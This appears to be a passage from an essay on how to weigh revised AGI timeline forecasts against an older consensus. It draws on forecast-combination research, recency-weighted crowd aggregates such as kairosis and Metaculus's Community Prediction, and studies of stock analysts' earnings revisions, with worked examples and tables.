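If the consensus is consistently five years too late, forecasters should move it from 2040 to 2035 before combining it with the newer forecast, and the weight of 0.77 would then give a date near 2032.7. A bias that both forecasts share is harder to correct. If everyone has underestimated how long it takes to get from good test scores to useful work, both dates are too early, and any weight between 0 and 1 still gives a date between 2032 and 2040. Forecasters with a long record can estimate a constant correction from their past errors, but for AGI there are no past errors to use.

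The spreads are also unknown, and they are easy to confuse with the intervals that forecasters publish. A reviser's 80% interval of 2029 to 2036 shows how confident she is. *s_r* measures how far off such forecasts turn out to be, so an overconfident forecaster can have a narrow interval and a large *s_r*.

A wrong guess about the spreads matters most when the two forecasts are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, raising *s_r* from 4 years to 7 lowers the reviser's weight from 0.77 to 0.39. With a correlation of 0.8, the same change lowers it from 1.24, which puts the combined forecast further from the consensus than the reviser's own, to 0.13, which nearly ignores her. In *Too similar to combine*, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) find the same instability in real combinations. They report that negative weights appear when forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate,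 and that estimates of those weights vary widely. According to *Combining Forecasts* (2020), forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and often highly so.

Finally, errors in AGI dates aren't symmetric. A forecast of 2040 made in 2026 can be at most 14 years too late, but it can be a century too early, and AGI may never arrive. A single spread of 6 years describes these errors badly, and if there is any chance of "never", the average squared error in years isn't finite. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) describes a result by Elliott and Timmermann that the best weights depend strongly on how skewed the errors are and on whether errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. A government that would suffer more from AGI arriving unexpectedly early than from preparing too soon should not use the weights above, even if it agreed with every number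 in them.

One way to avoid the skew is to combine the probabilities for a given year, such as the chance of AGI by 2035, because errors in probabilities are bounded and answers of "never" can be included. But the 0.77 weight applies only to dates, so this method needs a new weight calculated from errors in probabilities.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Anyone with a long enough record could estimate the two spreads and the correlation from past errors and put them into the formula. Economists have been doing this for half a century, but the weights they estimate often produce worse forecasts than a plain average. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. It is puzzling because the formula can produce equal weights, so with the right inputs it could never do worse than a plain average.

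The evidence for simple averages comes from many kinds of forecast. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed two decades of research and found nearly unanimous agreement that combining forecasts improves accuracy, and that simply averaging them often improves it dramatically. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 data series, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, according to Wang and colleagues. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes Bates and Granger's weights as performing poorly in practice.

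Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights from limited data. Claeskens and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where the estimated weight is unrelated to the forecasts being combined, this error raises the average squared forecast error by the variance of the weight times the average squared gap between the forecasts.

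In the worked example with a correlation of 0.3 and a reviser's spread of 4 years, the ideal weight gives an error spread of 3.7 years, compared with 4.1 years for equal weights. An estimated weight loses this advantage if it typically misses the ideal weight by 0.27. On a rough calculation, matching the accuracy of equal weights would take about half a dozen resolved forecasts from the same reviser and the same consensus, but no such pair has any resolved AGI forecasts.

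Smith and Wallis also support a cruder rule: ignore the correlation and weight each forecast by one over its average squared error. The reviser with a 4-year spread then gets a weight of 0.69 whatever the correlation. Even if she has all the evidence and should get a weight of 1, using 0.69 raises the error spread only from 4.0 years to 4.2. The rule still needs the two spreads, but it never produces a weight above 1 or below 0.

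Estimation error may not be the whole explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the process being forecast can change, so that weights fitted to one period fail in the next. This is a serious worry for AI, because a forecaster's record from before AI systems did much AI research may be a poor guide to the years after.

According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), two sets of weights must be surprisingly far apart before their forecasts differ meaningfully in accuracy. In the worked example, any weight on the reviser from 0.5 to 1 gives an error spread between 3.7 and 4.1 years, a difference of about four months. Choosing between 0.6 and 0.8 for a good reviser therefore makes very little difference.

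It's tempting to conclude that AGI forecasts should simply get equal weights. But equal weights among what? If the reviser is one of 100 people in the consensus, equal weight per person gives her 1%, and the date hardly moves from 2040. Equal weight per forecast, with the consensus counted as one, gives her 50% and a date of 2036. The research on the puzzle can't settle this, because it starts from a list of forecasts that somebody has already drawn up. It does give good reason to distrust precise weights. Whether a stale median of 99 people should count as one forecast or 99 is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much independent evidence those people had. (Large crowds in which every forecast has a known age allow a finer adjustment, which the next section covers.)

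### The best case for the reviser

The strongest argument for favoring an expert's recent revision is that averaging older forecasts cannot account for news that came out after they were made. For example, no respondent to the latest AI Impacts survey could have known about METR's findings from inside Anthropic.

An expert revising her forecast can also take into account the earlier consensus, which was formed without knowledge of her revision. A careful forecaster who knows that 1,580 researchers gave a median of 2042 will move her own date some way towards it before publishing. If she has already done so, a reader who averages her date with the survey's repeats the adjustment.

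The consensus also gains less from its size than one might think. Clemen cites a study by Libby and Blashfield in which most of the improvement from averaging came from the first two or three forecasts. If that holds for AI timelines, a handful of well-informed people who have all updated could achieve most of the noise reduction of a much larger, outdated survey, provided they haven't all made the same mistake. A later section covers that possibility.

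### The best case for the crowd

The main reason to give the consensus some weight is that a reviser almost never knows everything behind it. Bates and Granger warned that the forecast people discard "nearly always contains some useful independent information". Some of the survey's respondents, for example, may have watched AI projects stall for reasons that benchmarks don't measure. Their median reflects those experiences, but the reviser can't recover them from a single number and so can't know how far to move towards it.

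Bates and Granger also noted that forecasts can differ because one forecaster uses information the other has not considered, or because the two assume different relationships between the same facts. They said that combining forecasts in the second case doesn't necessarily improve on the better one. Revisions can differ in the same way. METR's report on Anthropic was new information, while Kokotajlo's lower requirement for an Automated Coder was largely a new assumption. Someone who has only changed an assumption does not have more evidence than the crowd, so the argument for giving the crowd no weight doesn't apply.

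Individual forecasts can also be noisy. Sarma and colleagues found that wording alone can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years, so an error spread of 8 years for a single forecaster seems quite possible. The reader usually can't tell whether a particular reviser is accurate or noisy, so this table gives the error spread under both possibilities, for a correlation of 0.3 and a consensus with a spread of 6 years.

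| Weight on reviser | If her spread is 4 years | If her spread is 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 0.5 | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.77 | 3.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 1 | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |

Moving halfway to the reviser's forecast beats staying with the consensus in both columns. Moving further reduces the error spread by at most a few months if the reviser is accurate, and increases it by a year or more if she is not. That seems to me a better argument for compromise than a general respect for crowds, but it too depends on the correlation. If the correlation is 0.8 and the reviser is noisy, moving halfway gives an error spread of 6.6 years, which is worse than ignoring her.

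Nobody can measure these quantities for AGI, so a reader has to look for signs of them in the reviser's writing. The most useful sign is that she states the best reasons for a later date and explains why she rejects them. A forecaster who has worked through Naam's objection that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, and has still moved to 2032, is closer to having all the evidence than one who cites only the latest measurement.

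## Does giving recent forecasts more weight make a crowd more accurate?

Giving newer forecasts more weight in an average or median (recency weighting) can make a crowd more accurate, but the gain is small and depends on the method. In a test on 650 Metaculus questions, a method that tries to detect when opinion changed did slightly better than a plain median, while two simpler methods did not. Weighting by age looked better in a large forecasting tournament, but the researchers combined it with other adjustments.

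### The cost of dropping old forecasts

*The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) surveys ways of combining forecasts of different ages. It starts from the expectation that forecasts improve as an event approaches and relevant information builds up. Its data come from volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, who predicted geopolitical events weeks or months ahead, and from participants in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, who predicted a few economic indices, sometimes several years ahead.

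Giving recent forecasts more weight loses some of the benefit of a large crowd. Older forecasts may miss the latest news, but they still help cancel other people's random errors. Suppose 100 people have forecast the date of a milestone, ten of them after an important piece of news. Each forecast has an independent random error with a spread of 8 years, and the 90 older forecasts are also 8 years too late on average because they don't reflect the news.

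Averaging only the ten new forecasts gives an error spread of 2.5 years. Averaging all 100 cuts the random part to 0.8 years but keeps 90% of the bias. The two averages are equally accurate if the old forecasts are about 2.7 years too late. If the news matters less than that, it is better to keep everyone. If only two people have updated, the old forecasts have to be about 5.7 years too late before dropping them pays off. (Errors that everyone shares don't affect this comparison, because neither average removes them.)

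Partial weights can do better than either extreme, so most methods reduce the influence of old forecasts gradually.

### How the methods work

The simplest method sorts the forecasts by time, drops the oldest 80% and takes the median of the rest. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2025) credit Himmelstein and colleagues with this rule and with suggesting weights that decay exponentially as forecasts age.

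Exponential decay multiplies a forecast's weight by a fixed fraction for each step into the past. At a rate of 10% per forecast, the newest forecast has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The steps can be days or forecasts, and Hassoun and colleagues count forecasts because people tend to forecast in bursts when news comes out. They then take a weighted median by sorting the forecasts from lowest to highest and adding up their weights until the sum passes half of the total weight.

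The Good Judgment Project, the University of Pennsylvania team that won a large US forecasting tournament, combined decay with two other adjustments. It gave more weight to people with better records, so an old forecast from an excellent forecaster could outweigh a new one from a mediocre forecaster. For example, if age halves the old forecast's weight but skill triples it, it counts 1.5 times as much as the new one. The team also recalibrated the combined probability to correct for the crowd's usual over- or underconfidence, for instance by moving it further from 50% (extremizing).

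Metaculus publishes a recency-weighted median called the Community Prediction. Under the formula usually given for it, the *n*th-oldest current forecast has a weight proportional to e^√*n*. With ten forecasters, the newest counts for about nine times as much as the oldest. The effect is much stronger in large crowds. With 2,000 forecasters, the newest 60 or so account for half the total weight.

Users can also help keep the aggregate current by withdrawing forecasts they no longer want counted. In the site's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the aggregate falls from 60% to 50% when the person at 60% withdraws. Users who still believe an old forecast can "reaffirm" it, which records the same forecast with a new date.

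### Looking for the moment when opinion changed

Kairosis estimates from the forecasts themselves when the crowd last changed its mind. It weights each forecast by the probability that it came after that change.

The method first assigns a probability to each possible time of the last relevant event, before considering what anyone predicted. Let *p* be the probability that such an event occurs between one forecast and the next, and let *R* be the number of forecasts so far. The starting probability that the last event came just before forecast *r* is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)^(*R* − *r*). Hassoun and colleagues set *p* to 1/10, so they expect an event about once every ten forecasts.

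The method next measures how well each possible change point explains the forecasts. It sorts the probabilities into five bins, each 20 percentage points wide. A change point is more plausible when the forecasts on each side of it cluster in a few bins, even if the two sides cluster in different bins.

The forecasts after a possible change are scored one at a time. Each of the five bins starts with a count of one, and each forecast adds one to its bin. The chance that the next forecast lands in a bin is that bin's count divided by the total count. Suppose there are three forecasts after the change, of 66%, 70% and 90%. The first two share a bin, so the three have a combined probability of 1/5 × 2/6 × 1/7, or about 0.0095. If they had fallen in three different bins, the probability would have been half that. The forecasts before the change get larger starting counts, 0.2 per bin for every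 earlier forecast, because a long history may contain several older changes and need not resemble a single opinion.

The probability of each change point is its starting probability multiplied by the scores for the two sides, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A forecast's weight is the total probability of the change points before it.

Hassoun and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 Metaculus question on whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. Forecasters were unusually active in early August, and their probabilities seemed to shift upwards. The method gave every forecast after that point a weight between 0.8 and 1, and every earlier one a weight below 0.25. The shift coincided with news that the Trump campaign had handed documents to a Senate committee, though Hassoun and colleagues do not claim that the news caused it.

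### Ten forecasts with one break

Suppose ten people forecast, one after another, whether an AI model will pass a certain test by the end of the year. The first seven give probabilities between 25% and 35%. A company then releases a stronger model, and the last three people say 66%, 70% and 90%. The table gives each forecast's weight relative to the newest one, using a decay rate of 10% per forecast and the kairosis settings described above.

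| Order | Forecast | Newest fifth | Exponential decay | Metaculus formula | Kairosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 25% | 0 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 35% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 28% | 0 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 32% | 0 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 30% | 0 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 34% | 0 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 66% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
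| 9 | 70% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted median** | | **80%** | **34%** | **66%** | **70%** |

The unweighted median is 33%. Exponential decay barely changes it, because the seven older forecasts still have 58% of the weight. A faster decay of 20% per forecast would have raised the median to 66%. By contrast, keeping only the newest fifth discards the forecast of one of the three people who knew about the new model, which gives the unusually confident 90% too much influence.

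Kairosis assigns a 44% probability to the last change having come just before the eighth forecast, so the weights jump there. Its estimate of 70% is also the unweighted median of the three forecasts made after the release, so it is a good summary of what informed people now think, but they could still be wrong about the new model.

### The test on 650 questions

Hassoun and colleagues compared four weightings on 650 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average question was open for 145 days and received 893 forecasts. They scored each method at three evenly spaced times while the question was open. These are the results for the medians:

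| Weighting | Brier score | Brier skill | Brier skill, early forecasts favoured | Log skill | Log skill, early forecasts favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Newest fifth | 0.143 | −0.135 | −0.159 | −0.011 | −0.023 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | −0.211 | −0.252 | −0.040 | −0.061 |

A skill score measures how much of the unweighted median's error a method removes. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the method increased the error, so higher is better, unlike with Brier scores. The log versions use a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Kairosis was the only method with positive skill on all four measures.

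The improvement is small. Lowering the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.137 reduces the typical miss from about 37.8 percentage points to about 37.0. The improvement on these questions is probably not due to chance, since the Brier skill of 0.060 is more than six times its reported margin of error.

The newest fifth looks worse in the skill columns than it is. Its Brier score matches the unweighted median's to three decimal places, yet its average skill is −0.135. This can happen because skill is a ratio calculated separately for each question. Suppose the unweighted median gives an event a 2% chance, the newest fifth gives it 4%, and it doesn't happen. The Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.0016, a trivial difference, but the second is four times the first, so the skill score is −3. A few questions like this can outweigh many on which the newest fifth did better. Keeping only the newest fifth probably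 made little difference on average and did some harm on questions that the crowd already had nearly right.

The exponential decay in this test was also extremely fast. At 10% per forecast, a forecast's weight halves after about seven more forecasts, which took roughly one day because there were 893 forecasts in 145 days. The paper describes this rate as near-optimal for both exponential decay and kairosis. But a very slow decay is practically the same as no decay, and the unweighted median scored better than the fast decay, so some slower rates must have scored better too. The test is therefore good evidence against following the last dozen forecasts, but much weaker evidence about a decay over months.

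The Metaculus data did not identify forecasters, and each could forecast as often as they liked. The unweighted median therefore includes forecasts that people had already replaced, and someone who forecast 20 times counted 20 times. The comparison did not include Metaculus's Community Prediction, so beating the unweighted median doesn't show that kairosis would also beat the site's own aggregate.

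Hassoun and colleagues, who invented kairosis, ran this test themselves and also checked the method's settings on Metaculus questions. In their sensitivity analysis, the method worked about equally well across a wide range of settings, which makes it less likely that they tuned it to succeed. The *International Journal of Forecasting* accepted the paper in 2025, according to the accepted manuscript.

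The evidence is weaker for forecasts of quantities, including the dates in AGI timelines. On more than 200 questions with numerical answers, the kairosis median had a skill of 0.042, only about one and a half times its margin of error. The newest fifth of forecasts did much worse, at −0.709, though that figure is also very uncertain. Exponential decay, at −0.098, was not clearly different from the plain median.

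### Why a tournament made decay look useful

Atanasov, Rescober, Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, report a much more encouraging result from the Good Judgment Project. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons, either in prediction markets or in polls where they stated probabilities, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But the team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and skilled forecasters, and recalibrated the results. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the comparison left out the superforecasters, so they can't explain the team polls' advantage.

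The result came from several methods combined, and there are reasons to doubt that discounting older forecasts accounted for most of it. The polls had their biggest advantage at the beginning of long questions, when there were few old forecasts to discount. Atanasov emphasised skill, telling Penn Almanac in *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* that accounting for it had improved the results.

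Recency and skill are also hard to separate. In a talk on predicting forecasters' accuracy, Himmelstein (2021) lists a tendency to revise one's beliefs in small steps among the traits of accurate forecasters, though past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy. People who revise often are more likely to have a recent forecast on any given day, so a rule that favours new forecasts will tend to favour good forecasters, even if the newest information adds little. If the people it keeps are good enough, using a smaller crowd may not reduce accuracy much. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which compared markets and team polls using tournament data, found that small, elite crowds outperformed larger, less skilled ones.

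This suggests that favouring recent forecasts may help less once the skilled forecasters have been identified. Skill weights may also add little to an aggregate that already favours recent forecasts. Until November 2024, Metaculus published a second aggregate that used a more elaborate model to weight and calibrate each user. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

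How quickly older forecasts should lose weight also depends on the pace of news. On a question about an election next month, a single day's news can make last week's forecasts obsolete, so it makes sense to discount them quickly. If little happens for half a year, the same discount throws away good forecasts just because they are old. Kairosis has an advantage here because it doesn't need to assume one pace for every question. It still follows the crowd when the crowd is wrong, as it did on four questions that Hassoun and colleagues show, where an uncertain crowd moved in the wrong direction, perhaps because it overreacted.

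*Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that Metaculus predictions were less accurate on questions where the forecast moved more. Hard questions probably produce both more movement and larger errors, so the finding doesn't show that updating makes predictions worse, a possibility one reader raised. Judging the effect of updating requires comparing old and new forecasts of the same event, as the kairosis test does.

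### What carries over to AGI questions

Newer forecasts of an election are better partly because less can change before the result. This advantage is much smaller for a distant event. Suppose surprises arrive at a steady rate, so that a forecast's average squared error grows in proportion to the time remaining. If AGI is 15 years away, a forecast made a year ago was made 16 years ahead, and its squared error would be only about 7% larger than that of a forecast made today. If AGI is two years away, the year-old forecast's squared error would be 50% larger. So people who expect AGI soon have more reason to ignore old forecasts than people who expect it late, and a general rule for weighting forecasts by age would have to assume something about when AGI will arrive, which is what the forecasts are trying to estimate.

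An analyst can partly correct an old forecast for its age without discarding it. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 50% chance by 2040. AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025, so the remaining 80% has to be scaled up to 100%. Her chance of AGI by 2040 is now 30/80, or 37.5%, even if she has learnt nothing else. An average that includes her original 50% will be too high for that reason.

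Methods that give recent forecasts more weight don't suit surveys well. The 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey answered in a single round, so the newest fifth of answers would just come from the people who were slowest to reply. It is more useful to compare survey rounds, or to compare a survey with forecasts made after a known event, such as METR's report on Anthropic. Anyone can check whether a forecast came before or after that report, so no statistical method is needed to guess when opinion changed.

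A more serious problem is that people who see the news and aren't persuaded by it often say nothing. Suppose 100 forecasters expect AGI in 2040, and a new result convinces 20 of them to move to 2032. The other 80 read the same result and leave their forecasts alone because they decide it changes nothing. The median of the newest fifth of forecasts is now 2032. The median of all 100 is also 2032 if they are weighted by the Metaculus formula, because the newest 20 hold about 70% of the weight. Yet all 100 people have read the result, and most of them still expect AGI in 2040. Kairosis would have the same problem, since it would receive the same cluster of new forecasts whether the other 80 people were out of date or unconvinced.

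On questions that resolve soon, people can eventually use scores to check whether a rule makes this mistake too often, and adjust the decay rate. No question about the date of AGI has resolved, so there are no scores to use. The best available remedy is to ask the silent forecasters whether they have seen the news and still hold their old view. If the 80 reaffirmed 2040, their forecasts would be as recent as those of the other 20, and the median would return to 2040.

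## Does a revision that departs from the consensus predict the outcome?

Company earnings are the best test of whether a revision predicts the outcome. Stock analysts forecast a company's earnings per share (its profit divided by the number of shares), revise those forecasts as news comes in, and see the actual figure within months. Departures from the consensus have some predictive value, especially when they come from analysts with good records, but the improvement over the consensus is small, and the forecasts furthest from it have the largest errors.

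### What the regression measures

The test needs a set of past revisions with known outcomes. For each one, take the consensus just before the revision and calculate how far from it the revised forecast was, and how far from it the outcome turned out to be. Then fit a straight line:

outcome − consensus = *a* + *b* × (revised forecast − consensus) + error

The slope *b* estimates from past results how much weight the revisions should have received. The combination formula derives the same weight from the spreads of the errors and their correlation. The constant *a* captures any steady bias in the consensus, such as analysts' habit of forecasting too high.

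Suppose the consensus is 2040, a forecaster moves to 2032, and there is no steady bias. The distance from the consensus is −8 years.

| Slope | Best date | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2040 | The distance from the consensus says nothing about the outcome |
| 0.6 | About 2035 | Outcomes tend to fall 60% of the way to the revised forecast |
| 1 | 2032 | The consensus adds nothing to the revised forecast |

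A slope above 1 would mean that revisers usually revise too little, so the best forecast would be earlier than 2032. If the slope were negative, a revision to 2032 would be a reason to forecast a date after 2040.

Suppose an analyst departs from the consensus on the earnings of five companies. The figures are in cents per share above or below the consensus.

| Company | Revised forecast | Actual earnings |
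|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −4 |
| B | −2 | 0 |
| C | +1 | +2 |
| D | +2 | 0 |
| E | +4 | +2 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.6 and a constant of zero. The analyst missed by 1.6 cents on average, and so did the consensus, so a simple contest between them ends in a draw. Yet going 60% of the way to the analyst's forecast each time would have cut the average miss to about 1 cent. A revision can therefore be worth using even if it is no more accurate than the consensus. (Five companies are far too few to trust the slope, and the example picks the 60% with hindsight.)

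Most of the studies below report whether the reviser or the consensus was more accurate, and readers can infer something about the slope from that. If there is no steady bias, the average squared error is lowest when the weight given to the revision equals the slope, and it rises equally on either side. Using the consensus alone means a weight of 0, and using the reviser's forecast alone means a weight of 1, so the reviser beats the consensus if the slope is above 0.5 and loses if it is below.

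### The newest forecast against all the others

O'Brien (1988) found that the most recent forecast of a company's earnings was more accurate than the mean or median of all forecasts. If that holds for squared errors too, the newest forecast should have received more than half the weight when combined with either one. Averaging still helped when only recent forecasts were included, so the problem with the consensus was that some of its forecasts were old. Brown (1991), in *Forecast selection when all forecasts are not equally recent*, examined which forecasts to use when their ages differ.

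O'Brien's result supports the claim that newer forecasts are more accurate, but it is weaker evidence about forecasters who depart from the consensus. The newest forecast may be very close to the consensus, or it may only reflect an announcement that other forecasters have yet to process. Michaely, Rubin and colleagues (2017), in *Lured by the Consensus*, studied annual earnings forecasts from 1992 to 2015 and found that errors shrank fastest around companies' quarterly results. An analyst who revises the day after such results has an advantage over those who have not yet revised, even without special insight.

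### Bold and herding revisions

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, call a revised forecast bold if it is above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both. They call all other revisions herding. If the AI consensus is in the 2040s, Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to 2030 during 2025 would count as herding, and his move back to about mid-2029 by April 2026 would count as bold. These labels describe only the direction of a revision, and a later section covers forecasters' reasons for revising.

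In US data from 1989 to 1998, bold forecasts were more accurate than herding forecasts. Herding revisions were also more closely related to the errors that remained after them. If an analyst has used her information properly, the size of her revision should not predict her remaining error. The stronger relation therefore suggests that the herding analysts left out information they could have used.

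Some of the advantage probably comes from the analysts themselves rather than from boldness. Clement and Tse found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had an accurate record, more experience or a larger employer, and less likely if they covered many industries. An average analyst wouldn't become as accurate as these analysts just by making bolder forecasts. *Local versus foreign analysts forecast accuracy* (2021) cites three studies in which herding towards the consensus improved forecasts. This is plausible for analysts with little information of their own, who can benefit from what others know.

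### When good analysts disagree with the consensus

A reader who knows which analysts have been accurate could ignore the others. Michaely and colleagues tested this by ranking each company's analysts by the accuracy of their last forecast before its annual results. They labelled the more accurate half "high quality" and followed both halves into the next year.

Analysts' rankings persisted only weakly from year to year. Being in the better half one year raised an analyst's chance of being there the next by about 4 percentage points, from a base of roughly 50%. Analysts who had been in the better half the previous year had an average error of 0.81% of the share price, compared with 0.89% for the rest.

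The next table compares the average forecast of the better analysts with the consensus of all analysts. Errors are percentages of the share price.

| Better analysts covering the company | Error of the consensus | Error of the better analysts' average | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.656 | 0.678 | −3.3% |
| 2 or more | 0.589 | 0.595 | −1.1% |
| 3 or more | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.2% |
| 4 or more | 0.461 | 0.455 | 1.2% |
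| 6 or more | 0.404 | 0.396 | 2.0% |
| 8 or more | 0.377 | 0.367 | 2.7% |
| 10 or more | 0.346 | 0.337 | 2.6% |

Across all companies, dropping the weaker analysts made the forecast worse, because their estimates had helped average out noise. Dropping them helped only where at least four better analysts remained, and even there the average error on a $100 share fell only from 46.1 cents to 45.5 cents.

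A small gain in accuracy is still compatible with a substantial weight. Since the better analysts beat the consensus at these companies, the slope on their distance from it should be above 0.5. How far above depends on how much the two averages usually differ. If the typical gap is 10 cents on a $100 share, the slope is about 0.77, and if it is 20 cents, the slope is about 0.57. (This is a rough calculation that treats average misses as error spreads.)

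It's also slightly surprising that the better analysts ever beat the consensus. The model that Michaely and colleagues use to explain their results assumes that every analyst's error is independent. With equal numbers in each half, the better half's average can then beat the consensus only if the weaker analysts' errors have more than 1.7 times the spread of the better analysts'. The measured difference is about 10%. A more likely explanation is that analysts share most of their error, and the better ones have slightly less of it. Averaging more forecasts removes individual noise but leaves the shared error, which would explain why the better analysts do better against the consensus as their number grows.

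Michaely and colleagues call the gap between the better analysts' average and the consensus a "predicted surprise", but they tested it on share prices, which are only indirect evidence about earnings. They simulated buying shares when the gap was positive and betting against them when it was negative. The strategy earned 0.14% over the two days starting with the earnings announcement, or 0.20% when they used only large gaps. Both returns were statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. Under one alternative definition of the better analysts, the return fell to 0.10% and was not significant. The predicted surprise seems to have the right sign slightly more often than not.

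Michel and Pandes (2013) report in *Analyst Forecast Revisions and Overconfidence* that Gleason and Lee (2003) also used share prices, and studied how they keep drifting after analysts revise their forecasts. The drift depended on the size of the revision and on whether the analyst was an "All-Star", and it was more pronounced at companies with fewer analysts. If we treat a share price as investors' collective forecast, this is closer to evidence that a revision predicts how other people's forecasts will change than that it predicts earnings.

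### Good analysts revise later

In *Analyst Characteristics, Timing of Forecast Revisions, and Analyst Forecasting Ability*, Kim, Lobo and Song (2011) studied 242,701 revisions of quarterly earnings forecasts from 1990 to 2009. They found that analysts with more experience, better records and larger employers revised later in the quarter, as did those who covered fewer companies and industries. Analysts who wait can read other analysts' forecasts and newer company statements, so rankings based on final errors reflect timing as well as skill.

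The same problem affects the findings of Michaely and colleagues. They ranked analysts on their last forecast before the results, and their controls didn't include the age of that forecast. Some of their "high quality" analysts may have been the ones who updated last.

Kim and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of revising late by comparing each revision with the previous day's consensus. Suppose a company earns $1.00, the consensus was $0.90 and the revised forecast is $0.95. The revision missed by 5% and the consensus by 10%, so the revision's relative error is −5 percentage points. Under this measure, an analyst who revises late has to beat a consensus that has also had longer to improve.

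After accounting for timing, analysts with accurate records, larger employers and fewer companies to cover still did better on this measure, so a good record seems to reflect some real ability. The evidence for general experience is weaker, because the result held when the researchers measured timing in days but not when they divided the quarter into periods.

The correction is probably incomplete. The consensus in this study averaged every analyst's latest forecast since the previous quarter's results, so some forecasts could be many weeks old. Someone who revises just after a profit warning is therefore compared with people who forecast before it. Kim and colleagues found that revisions beat the consensus by more as the results approached, even after they allowed for who was revising. Late revisers may have had better private information, or the consensus may have contained more stale forecasts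 by then. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to repeat the comparison after the other analysts had responded to the same news.

This problem is much larger for AI timelines. If a November 2026 forecast turns out to be closer to the outcome than the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, that will be poor evidence that the forecaster was better, because she had 23 more months of news.

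Timing also complicates the claims of companies that sell weighted earnings estimates, which typically favour recent forecasts and analysts with good records. Their accuracy figures are marketing claims until someone independent reproduces them. Suppose a vendor advertises that, when its estimate is far from the consensus, it correctly predicts the direction of 70% of earnings surprises. Kim and colleagues describe evidence that managers guide analysts' forecasts down before the results so that their companies can beat them. Always predicting a positive surprise might therefore work well too, so the 70% means little until the vendor compares it with that rule. The vendor should also show that its estimate beats a plain average of equally recent forecasts.

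### The trouble with extreme revisions

Michel and Pandes report the worst result for forecasters who depart from the consensus, using annual earnings forecasts from 1985 to 2012. They sorted each month's forecasts into fifths by their distance from the previous month's consensus. They call this distance a revision, although it doesn't depend on the analyst's own earlier forecast. They describe the farthest fifth as "almost five times less accurate" than the closest fifth.

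| | Modest fifth | Extreme fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from consensus | 0.04% | 4.07% |
| Average error | 1.05% | 5.94% |
| Median error | 0.24% | 2.17% |
| Average disagreement among analysts | 0.26% | 1.94% |
| Average volatility of earnings | 0.56% | 2.85% |
| Median value of the company | $2.9 billion | $0.57 billion |

(The percentages are of the share price.)

Michel and Pandes attribute the difference to overconfidence, meaning that analysts give their private information too much weight. But the extreme forecasts were mostly about smaller companies with more volatile earnings, where any forecaster would make larger errors. The study also doesn't compare the extreme forecasts with the consensus they departed from. A forecast only 0.04% from the consensus is practically the consensus, so the modest fifth's error of 1.05% shows how accurate the consensus was for the easier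 companies, but not for the harder ones.

That omission matters a great deal because the slope depends on the direction of the error. An average forecast in the extreme fifth was 4.07% above the consensus and wrong by 5.94%. If actual earnings were higher than the forecast, the consensus missed by 10% and the analyst moved in the right direction but not far enough, which implies a slope of about 2.5. If earnings were lower than the forecast, the consensus missed by only 1.9% and the analyst moved in the wrong direction, which implies a slope of about −0.5.

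Difficulty, at least as Michel and Pandes measured it, explains only part of the gap. Among companies where analysts disagreed most, the extreme forecasts' average error was 3.67 points larger than the modest forecasts'. Where analysts disagreed least, it was still 2.15 points larger. Greater distance from the consensus also went with lower accuracy after Michel and Pandes controlled for company size, industry and several other factors.

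The time left before a company's results may explain some of the rest. As the company's financial year comes to an end, forecasts move closer to both the consensus and the actual result. Companies end their financial years in different months, so the extreme forecasts in any month may disproportionately be for companies with more of the year left.

The researchers also found that 47% of the analysts in the extreme fifth one year were there again the next, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They took this as a sign of a lasting trait. But analysts tend to stay with the same companies (for about 15 quarters on average in Kim and colleagues' sample), so an analyst who covers volatile companies would keep appearing in the extreme fifth even without being unusually confident.

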